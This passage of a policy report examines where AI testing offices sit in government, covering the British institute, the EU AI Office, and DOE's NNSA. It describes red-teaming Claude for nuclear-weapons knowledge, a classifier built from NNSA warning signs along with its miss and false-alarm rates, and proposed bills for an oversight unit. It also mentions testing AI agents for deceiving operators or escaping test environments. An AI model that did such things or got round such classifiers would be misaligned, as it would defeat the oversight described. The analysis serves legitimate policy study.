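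Britain offers the strongest evidence that an AI testing office can do good work inside a department that promotes AI. The British institute is legally similar to CAISI, but its results have been far better. Political interests may explain part of the difference. Most leading models come from American companies, so a bad test result usually does less political harm to British ministers than it would to an American president. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London.

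The institute's openness still depends on ministers' goodwill, because nothing in British law would stop a technology secretary from ending its reports as abruptly as the Americans did. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he planned to turn the institute into an arm's-length body and make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. By the end of 2025 he had left that post, and the government had done neither.

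### The European AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024, inside the department responsible for digital policy. Unlike the other two bodies, it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

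These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's main powers to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require changes. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

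The AI Office also promotes the industry. It supports AI research and robotics, helps startups get access to public supercomputers and encourages companies to adopt AI. When it reorganized in June 2024, it had five units. One handled regulation and compliance, and another the safety of the most powerful models. The other three worked on research and robotics, innovation policy, and AI for purposes such as medicine and weather forecasting. The office also had a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs.

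All of these units reported to Lucilla Sioli, which is less separation than the AEC had after 1961. In Brussels, as at the AEC, the people at the top are responsible for both oversight and promotion. The commissioners can fine AI companies, and they also want Europe to have more of them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, partly to reduce the burden on business. It did not propose changing the date its powers over general-purpose models take effect.

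The law provides some protection that the AEC's regulators lacked. Companies can challenge fines at the EU's Court of Justice. An independent scientific panel can formally alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The office does not have to agree, but it would have trouble claiming later that it had not been warned. The AEC's safeguards panel had a similar role in the Fermi case.

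The office's promotional role could also make it too strict with foreign developers and too easy on a domestic one such as France's Mistral. Most of the powerful models it oversees are American, while the companies it helps are mainly European. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to know which developers it will favor.

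## AI promotion and weapons-related AI testing in the Department of Energy, 2024 to 2026

DOE has a legal barrier between its AI testers and the officials who promote AI, unlike CAISSI, the British institute and the EU's AI Office. Its Office of Science funds AI research, while the NNSA tests commercial models for knowledge of nuclear weapons, and the science officials cannot command NNSA staff. This makes DOE the closest existing case to a separate AI testing unit inside a department that promotes the technology.

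### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump ordered DOE to lead a national effort to speed up science with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. DOE is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

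The energy secretary is responsible for carrying out the order. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, runs the program. Michael Kratsios provides general leadership, and he is also one of the two White House officials CAISSI's senior staff were to report to.

Trump told DOE to protect the platform against theft and vet its users, but not to check whether the resulting models have dangerous abilities. The secretary's annual report to the president must cover subjects including scientific results, partnerships and commercialization, but is not required to cover the models' risks.

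LawAI, a legal think tank, points out that the order could not provide any money. DOE announced the first $320 million in awards that December, mostly for work at its own laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In July 2026, Kratsios told a House committee that federal agencies would spend $5 billion on AI for science and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Gil denies reports that his office has diverted other research money to Genesis.

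By October, DOE had chosen 297 projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists the 12 largest new ones, which total $159 million and include a simulation of a fusion device and tools for designing enzymes. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that companies have promised another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to their models. A consortium of outside partners grew from about 40 organizations in July to about 70 in November.

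Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, which is still 47 times CAISSI's annual allocation. Gil told Wilkinson that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress," and he wants a law to make the program permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). He therefore needs successes to show lawmakers, and he needs companies to keep contributing.

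### Secrets that nobody has to classify

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts "red-teamed" the model by trying to make it reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They worked in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. DOE's web page *AI* describes the NNSA as leading the government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

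The tests require security clearances because of the Atomic Energy Act. Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them, but under the 1954 act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret." DOE may give people access to its Restricted Data only after a background investigation, and anyone who passes it on illegally can go to prison.

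The rule arguably also covers private citizens. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months, until another publication printed similar material and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided the rule's scope.

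A language model could piece together a weapon design from open sources, as Morland did, but much faster. Its answer might be Restricted Data even though nobody had leaked anything. A tester without a clearance might not know whether the answer was right. A cleared expert who recognized a correct answer could not tell the company, because confirming it would reveal the secret. Anthropic therefore could not evaluate Claude on the hardest nuclear questions by itself, and the NNSA cannot publish detailed results. CAISI would face the same restrictions if it took over the tests and would still need the weapons laboratories' experts.

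### A filter built from a list of warning signs

After about a year of red-teaming, the NNSA, DOE's laboratories and Anthropic developed a classifier, a program that separates conversations suggesting an attempt to develop a nuclear weapon from those about subjects such as nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

The NNSA could not share weapons secrets with Anthropic, which in turn could not share its users' private conversations. To work around this, according to Anthropic's August 2025 account of the project, the NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Such a list can describe worrying questions without giving the answers. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier.

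To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic generated harmful and harmless prompts similar to examples from the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 of these generated prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

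The reported 96 percent is the share of these artificial prompts that the classifier labeled correctly, or 96.2 percent to be exact. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and did not flag any harmless ones. Its only errors were therefore the 5.2 percent of harmful prompts that it missed, and those made up 3.8 percent of the whole test. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful:

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

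In a test of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed 11.

Real users rarely ask about nuclear weapons, and hardly any of those who do are dangerous. Suppose a million conversations include 100 dangerous ones and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. A perfect score on about 80 harmless prompts cannot rule out a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, or even one in a hundred.

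The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled them harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Those prompts were a somewhat better test than the artificial ones, though the red team was deliberately writing suspicious questions.

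The classifier is a useful safeguard, and the method lets a company benefit from secret knowledge without receiving it. But the 96 percent figure measures only how well the classifier sorts conversations. The NNSA's red-teaming examined how much Claude could help someone build a bomb, but Anthropic's account of the classifier does not include those results, so the public has no measure of that risk.

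### The tester as customer

The NNSA also wants AI for its own work. On December 1, 2025, a week after Trump's order, it asked AI developers, universities and others how they could help it build and run AI on classified systems. NNSA (2025) lists faster nuclear weapons development as part of the agency's work under Genesis, and calls for "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. That week the Office of Science also asked for advice on self-improving models, in the Department of Energy's *Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), so DOE's promotional and security sides were seeking much the same product from the same industry.

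Both requests followed a 2025 law that gave DOE $150 million to develop AI models with industry. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains what "self-improving" means here. A model helps scientists design experiments, supercomputers run them as simulations, and the laboratories use the results to train the model further.

By June 2026 the NNSA, which Congress had separated from DOE's science offices, had produced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Scientists designed it with AI on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos and El Capitan at Livermore, and made it partly by 3D printing. They dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful tests. NNSA (2026) reports that it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to produce than by traditional manufacturing,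 and calls it "the first tangible demonstration" of the Genesis platform, part of Gil's program.

The AI was a commercial frontier model. The NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the laboratories had licensed it with safeguards configured for national security work. They ran it on classified computers not connected to outside networks. It is consistent for the NNSA to want a model that helps its own weapons designers and a public version that refuses to help anyone else design weapons. But the NNSA now depends on the companies for its own weapons work while judging them on whether their public models refuse such requests.

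Other companies and laboratories have similar ties. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on Venado, and Livermore uses Claude. Anthropic has a partnership under Genesis that could reach all 17 national laboratories, and its announcement lists the nuclear classifier among the company's past projects with DOE. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the NNSA partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. The tests were therefore also a step toward making the government a customer. In slides for a 2025 talk, Bremer, a computer scientist at Livermore, described the NNSA's partnerships with AI companies as "mutually beneficial."

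No one has shown that the NNSA treated a supplier leniently, and it has good reasons not to. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is part of its mission, and it would share the blame if a terrorist learned to build a nuclear weapon from a model it had tested. If a supplier loses favor with the administration, as Anthropic did in their 2026 dispute over military uses of its models, officials might also want a harsher finding than the evidence supports.

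The 1999 law protects the NNSA's testers from only some of this pressure. It separates the NNSA from the rest of DOE, so Gil cannot order the testers to soften a finding that would embarrass a Genesis partner. But the energy secretary, whom Trump made responsible for Genesis, can still direct them through Williams, and Williams himself wants the companies' models for warhead work. The same conflict of interest therefore exists inside the NNSA and in the secretary's office.

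Security clearances keep weapons secrets from companies and foreign governments, but they also keep test results from outsiders who might notice if a finding had been softened. DOE's arrangement therefore protects the secrets much better than the integrity of the tests. CSIS warns that the secrets also face new risks because many AI systems and cloud tools around the laboratories run on less restricted networks, where a hacker trying to steal a company's model might also learn something about nuclear work.

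The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related objection to the classified cyber tests that Trump ordered in June, which is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers working for the Defense Department assess the models, because these centers have cleared staff and do not depend on AI developers for money. DOE's national laboratories also have cleared staff, but they are less independent of the developers because Genesis relies on companies for computing and models. The NNSA's AI tests also have no equivalent of the outside board that checks safety at DOE's weapons plants.

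### Poneman's case for the laboratories

In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024), Daniel Poneman, deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014, argued for a larger DOE role in AI. He thought DOE could help advance AI and make it safe because it had three of the world's fastest supercomputers, nearly 80 years of experience with nuclear secrets, and a long practice of hiring contractors to run its laboratories. He did not want a new Manhattan Project, since private companies already lead in AI and no government can monopolize it.

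Poneman also pointed to Idaho National Laboratory, which helps competing companies develop reactors while keeping each company's designs confidential from the others. AI companies would need similar protection before they let the same scientists examine their unreleased models. He added that DOE could help supply the electricity AI needs and called for a comprehensive AI law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

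His points about computers and confidentiality are strong. The others are less helpful for a testing office, which judges AI and so doesn't need the electricity required to build it. DOE's experience with secrets includes the security failures that led Congress to create the NNSA. The 1954 act also gave the AEC conflicting duties that Congress later had to separate. Idaho's work with reactor companies is promotion, even if the laboratory guards their designs carefully.

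Another objection is that expertise in nuclear weapons does not prepare someone to test for other dangers. The government holds the answers to the hardest nuclear questions, and a would-be bomb maker also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and closely guarded. In biology, much of the dangerous knowledge is in published journals, many materials are easy to buy, and the important question is often whether a model can help a novice with practical laboratory work. Cyberattack skills change quickly, and testers can measure them directly by letting a model attack a simulated network. For loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, there are no secret answers to check a model against, and most of the people who study it work at AI companies or in small research groups.

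The government already partly divides the work this way, since the June White House order leaves the final decision on cyber capabilities to the NSA's director. For chemical, biological and other threats, the Department of Energy claims only to coordinate assessments.

The objection is stronger against the NNSA than against DOE as a whole. DOE helped start the Human Genome Project in the 1980s, and its laboratories employ biologists, chemists and computer security experts. LawAI sees Genesis as a chance for the government to learn how to oversee AI-enabled science, including research that could be misused. A testing unit could use the laboratories' secure buildings and computers for almost any kind of dangerous model. It would have to recruit specialists in AI behavior mostly from the companies it tests, as CAISSI does. Gil's program would compete for the same people.

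## Proposals for a separate AI oversight unit, 2024 to 2026

A testing office could use the Department of Energy's experts and secure buildings whichever department it belonged to, but Congress still has to decide who should run it and what it may do. Since 2024, members have introduced several bills, and two private groups have published designs. Most of these proposals would leave the testers under a secretary who also promotes AI, and none had become law by early December 2026.

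### Writing the NIST center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wanted far more money for the NIST center, also sponsored a bill to give it a legal basis. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would keep the center in NIST and let the commerce secretary appoint its director, who would have no fixed term. Testing would remain voluntary for companies, and the director could not make or enforce rules. The center would have to ensure American leadership in AI research and development, so it would keep part of the promotional role Lutnick gave it in 2025. The law would expire after five years.

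The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the center's current allocation. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin suggested that the center might need more than the amendments proposed, but he wanted to settle the amount later to avoid endangering the bill.

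Under the bill, a secretary could no longer abolish the center by executive decision. The director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council and the president's science office. That would make it harder for officials to leave the center out of their decisions, as they did in the summer of 2026.

The provisions on publication are much weaker. The director may publish an evaluation but is not required to. The center could not release a company's information without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These limits would encourage companies to volunteer their models, but the center might learn of a serious danger from a company's files and be unable to tell the public or a regulator.

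The secretary could also choose to study whether the center should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department. NOAA already has that status, and its officials told GAO that it gave them no special independence.

In February, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced a similar bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952). It would require NIST's director to set up the center, but the section creating the center does not provide for a separate head or specify a budget. The center would help companies and agencies develop voluntary methods for assessing AI, but it would also look for techniques to promote AI development and list occupations that need training in AI. NIST would consult a group including AI developers at least four times a year.

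Companies would decide which of the material they supplied was confidential, and NIST could publish only aggregated information that did not identify its source. The public might learn that models in general were getting better at biology, but not which company's model had helped a novice. A more useful part of the bill would have NIST and DOE run joint facilities to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with classified facilities at the national laboratories if necessary. NIST's testers would then have the secure facilities they lack without moving to DOE. MeriTalk reports that an earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, but it went no further.

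By October, Cantwell wanted more than voluntary methods and released a six-point framework. Under it, NIST would set safety standards for advanced models, the government and private groups would test the models continuously, and auditors would check that companies complied. According to a committee aide in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the penalties are still open to negotiation and could be civil or criminal. The framework has no legislative text yet.

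Cantwell's plan would worsen the conflict of interest at NIST. If NIST's standards became binding, the agency would both help companies sell their products and set the rules that could keep those products off the market. The AEC had that combination of duties from 1954.

### A regulator under the commerce secretary

Obernolte also proposed binding rules in June, when he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It too would write the NIST center into law, under a director chosen by the commerce secretary (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The center would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and receive their reports on AI companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

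Large developers would have to publish their safety plans, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. Safety groups objected mainly to a three-year ban on state laws that regulate AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the auditing rules "aggressive."

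On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The House sent it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, the commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive accident reports. The bill gives the NIST center no role.

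The heaviest duties would apply to companies that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier, give it full access and undergo an assessment at least every six months. The verifier would send its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so neither could change it before the other saw it. The company would then have 30 days to publish a version with sensitive details removed. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the reports.

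A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Such a risk could involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, and for renewable periods of 90 days with a final one. Companies could challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

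The FRONTIER Act is the strongest of the federal bills and would give the government a power that CAISI has never had. Only the secretary could use that power. He would have to consult the under secretary but would not need the under secretary's agreement. The act would therefore separate regulation from promotion no more than the AEC did in 1961.

The secretary's order would also be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop presidential advisers from improvising such restrictions and give companies a clear procedure. But if the secretary refused to act, nobody else could restrict a model on that ground.

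Two technical choices weaken the bill further. First, verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its dangers. Someone must eventually make that judgment, but a verifier who makes it can approve a dangerous model by being optimistic about its benefits. Second, the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the under secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing, the law would not cover those models.

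Registration fees would pay for registering companies, but the bill authorizes no money for the rest of the under secretary's work. That work includes three sets of regulations due within 180 days, according to the sponsors' account, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would instead create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most powerful models to submit them before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that refused to submit a model could not release it, but the model would not have to pass the evaluation. The energy secretary would therefore oversee compulsory tests of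 companies whose computing and models he needs for the Genesis Mission.

An earlier bill, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2024, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Designs from outside Congress

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center for the Commerce Department. The center could avoid civil service pay limits. The Federation estimates that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the government's usual maximum and senior researchers at least five times as much. It also thinks some researchers would accept lower pay to work on important problems and publish freely, as those who leave industry for universities already do.

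A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a larger one, the Federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center with about 700 employees and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

The proposal would help with staffing much more than with independence. The laboratory would look for security risks in AI models, but it would also support American AI exports and advise the government in trade negotiations. CAISSI would oversee it, and Commerce would decide whether to renew its contract. Because Commerce wants to sell American models abroad, the laboratory would have a reason to find them safe. The Federation wrote the proposal to appeal to the Trump administration, which may explain the emphasis on exports.

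The most far-reaching proposal comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the testing center into an independent commission outside the Commerce Department. The president would nominate commissioners to staggered terms and the Senate would confirm them, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. Fees from AI companies could fund the agency.

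Companies would need a license to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Large data centers and developers building applications on a licensed model would need separate licenses. A board of experts could order a dangerous model shut down. The regulator would prohibit some systems, including any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

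The prohibitions make this plan unlikely to pass, but Congress could adopt the commission without them. ControlAI acknowledges that leaving Commerce has benefits and drawbacks, and would accept keeping the regulator there or putting it in another civilian department.

| Proposal | Form | Head | Money | Power over a model | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill on the NIST center | Ordinary office | Director chosen by the commerce secretary | $20 million a year | None | Through committee in June |
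| Young-Cantwell bill | Ordinary office | NIST's director | No figure for the center | None | Before a Senate committee |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Ordinary office with regulatory duties | Director chosen by the commerce secretary | For Congress to decide | Licenses the auditors | Draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Office under the secretary | Under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary | Fees for registration only | The secretary can suspend it | Before two House committees |
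| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Program under the secretary | The energy secretary | For Congress to decide | Can require testing before release | Not passed |
| Cantwell framework | Ordinary office with binding standards | NIST's director | For Congress to decide | Undecided | No bill text |
| Federation's laboratory | Contractor working for Commerce | The contractor's choice | Tens of millions to about $130 million a year | None | Proposal only |
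| ControlAI's regulator | Independent commission | Several commissioners | Company fees | Can refuse a license or order a shutdown | Proposal only |

Of these proposals, only ControlAI's regulator would separate testing from promotion. None of the others would create a semi-autonomous agency, although Congress has had a model in the NNSA since 1999. The NNSA's poor reputation and the testing center's small size may have discouraged lawmakers. But several sponsors want a much larger center, and the FRONTIER Act would create a regulator that could cost AI companies billions of dollars. A semi-autonomous agency would be better suited to regulating these companies than an under secretary whom the commerce secretary can ignore.

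### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Every bill that has not passed expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so even the House bill that won a unanimous committee vote will have to start again.

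Lawmakers and their aides expect many new AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, is likely to chair the House Science Committee, and Maria Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Both committees oversee NIST. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) expects Democrats to use subpoenas to oversee technology more closely. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, so Lofgren and Cantwell could demand the test results that officials stopped CAISI from publishing in June.

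Passing a law will be harder. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the morning after the election, that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, and that strong AI legislation was much more likely. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. President Trump also still has his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even Hashim's highest figures would leave Democrats 11 senators and 29 representatives short.

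Any law before 2029 will therefore probably need Trump's signature or broad Republican support. That favors bills with sponsors from both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act, over ControlAI's commission. The elections also give Democrats a reason to change those bills, because neither the NIST center's director nor the under secretary for AI security would need Senate confirmation, and the new majority would have no say in either appointment.

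### An invented case

The following case is invented. In the spring of 2028, an American company plans to release a new model in three weeks. Testers ask 40 people without laboratory training to carry out a harmless procedure that resembles one step in preparing a dangerous virus. Thirteen of the 20 who can use the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 who have only a search engine. The testers conclude that the company should improve its safeguards before the release. The secretary of their department announced a partnership with the company nine days before they reached this conclusion.

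The secretary can ask for a larger trial instead of ordering anyone to change a number. Any scientist would welcome a larger trial, but it would take two months, and the model would be on sale by then.

The table shows who could interfere under each design. Congress controls the money in every case, so the table lists only who else could cut it. Nobody has proposed a semi-autonomous agency or an independent agency under the president, so the entries for those designs show what would apply if Congress copied the NNSA and the Environmental Protection Agency, respectively.

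| Design | Delay or edit the finding | Cut the money | Dismiss the head | Publish | Stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST center under the House bill | NIST's director or the secretary | NIST's director or the secretary | The secretary | The center's director, if superiors allow it | Nobody under the bill |
| Under secretary in the FRONTIER Act | Nobody can edit the verifier's report in secret; the secretary can delay acting on it | The secretary | The secretary | The company, with redactions | The secretary alone |
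| DOE program under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The energy secretary | The energy secretary | The energy secretary | The energy secretary | Nobody, once the company has taken part |
| Federation's laboratory | The contractor, or Commerce through the contract | Commerce | The contractor | The contractor, if the contract allows it | Nobody |
| Semi-autonomous agency | Its head or the secretary | The secretary or the White House | The president | Its head, unless the secretary objects | Its head or the secretary, if Congress grants the power |
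| Independent agency under the president | Its head or the White House | The White House | The president | Its head, unless the White House objects | Its head, if Congress grants the power |
| ControlAI's commission | A majority of commissioners | The companies, if they pay less in fees | The president | A majority of commissioners | The expert board |

At the NIST center, the director could take the result straight to the National Security Council, whose staff might persuade the president to impose export controls, as the administration did with Anthropic's models. The director would also have a legal right to publish the result. But the secretary could then dismiss the director, so this right would help only a director willing to lose the job.

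Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would probably run the trial. The secretary could not hide the verifier's report from the under secretary or from state attorneys general who had signed up. He could still argue that the danger was not imminent because nobody had yet tried to make the virus. The bill requires him to give written reasons for suspending a model but not for declining to suspend one. If the company received the report on the day of the finding, it could wait 30 days to publish the report, which would be nine days after it released the model.

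Under the DOE program, by contrast, the company could not avoid the test, but a bad result would not block the release. The energy secretary could keep the result secret, perhaps for good security reasons, and nobody outside would know there was a problem to act on.

The Federation's laboratory would employ its own scientists, so Commerce could not fire them. But Commerce could give the laboratory less work the following year or choose another contractor when the contract expired. A contractor that wanted the renewal might suggest the larger trial without being asked.

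A semi-autonomous agency would work better if someone less senior than the secretary had arranged the partnership. An assistant secretary for trade could not give the testers orders or ask their managers to delay, but the secretary still could, through the agency's head. If Congress gave the agency a provision like the one that lets the weapons laboratories send technical findings to Congress, a tester could report the result even if the secretary and the agency's head objected.

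The secretary would have no authority over an independent agency. He could complain to the president, who would have to choose between the partnership and the warning. ControlAI's commission would be even stronger, because the company would have needed a license before training the model, and the expert board could order it shut down. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the commissioners, but they would already have recorded the finding.

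The answers would change if the president had announced the partnership. An independent agency would be in much the same position as the NIST center, since both would answer to a president with a conflict of interest. The commission would be only somewhat safer.

### Objections to a separate unit

Few people can test advanced AI models well, and most of them also want to do research. A separate unit might isolate them from NIST's measurement scientists and replace one team with two weak ones. In 1957, Anderson's staff gave a similar reason for keeping the AEC together. This is a serious objection to separating testers from research, but it applies less to separating them from promotion, because they would lose little by working apart from the experts in the Commerce Department's trade offices. When Congress split the AEC, it gave the NRC its own research office. It could likewise let AI testers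 run experiments, publish papers and work with NIST's laboratories by agreement.

Pay is a bigger obstacle to recruitment than the unit's place in government. The House bill's 15 specially paid experts could earn as much as the vice president. That would help, but the unit would still have to compete with companies offering several times the usual government maximum. A separate agency with the same pay rules would also struggle to recruit.

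A small independent agency would also have no cabinet secretary to defend it. Augustine and Mies rejected independence for the nuclear weapons program partly for this reason, and a testing office is much easier to overlook than a nuclear arsenal. But a secretary's influence helps only if the secretary uses it for the testers, and having a secretary did not prevent CAISI's troubles in 2026. The House bill would give the testers some influence of their own by guaranteeing them a seat in White House discussions. Semi-autonomy has an advantage over full independence here, because it keeps the secretary as a possible ally.

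Duplicate support staff would take up a larger share of a small agency's budget than of a large one's. If a separate agency needed 15 lawyers, accountants, personnel officers and other support staff, at $250,000 each including overhead, they would cost $3.75 million a year. That is 38 percent of CAISSI's present allocation and 19 percent of the House bill's $20 million, but less than 4 percent of the $100 million that Obernolte proposed. Congress should probably not separate the center until lawmakers are ready to enlarge it.

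The NNSA's experience suggests that duplicate approvals do more harm than the expense of duplicate staff. An AI testing agency could leave payroll and buildings to its parent department and keep its own lawyer, press officer and security staff. Congress would have to specify which of the department's rules applied, because DOE and the NNSA never agreed on that on their own.

Some scientists worry that a unit created for security would classify everything. University researchers might then be unable to find its mistakes, and people who value publishing might refuse to work there. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would increase this risk by putting the tests in a department with a long history of secrecy. However, CAISSI's work did not remain public even though it stayed in an open science agency, so the rules on publication matter more than the unit's location.

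Different tests also need different amounts of secrecy. Cantwell's committee aide suggested that testing a model's ability to design biological or nuclear weapons might require national security experts, while private testers could check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. A unit that divided its work this way could publish most of its research on deception and restrict the details of its weapons work.

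Moving the testers out of Commerce might put them under the White House or the intelligence agencies, whose officials have already taken over some of CAISSI's work and stopped its reports. ControlAI advises against putting its regulator in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal limits on how those agencies deal with Americans would make it hard to work with American companies. Security agencies also use AI, which gives them reasons to protect their suppliers or keep a dangerous ability secret.

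This is the hardest objection to answer, because any agency in the executive branch now depends on the president's tolerance. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left more room for bodies that gather information for Congress, but none of the eight proposals takes this approach. Congress could put a small testing team in the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. The team could not restrict a model, and companies might refuse to cooperate unless a law required it. But it could repeat some of the executive branch's tests and tell Congress if the results differed.

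### Provisions that would protect the testers

Congress could adopt most of the following rules whether or not it moves the testing center:

- A director with Senate confirmation and a fixed term of five or six years, starting in the middle of a presidential term. The president could probably still dismiss a director who had power over companies, but a new administration would not inherit a vacancy.
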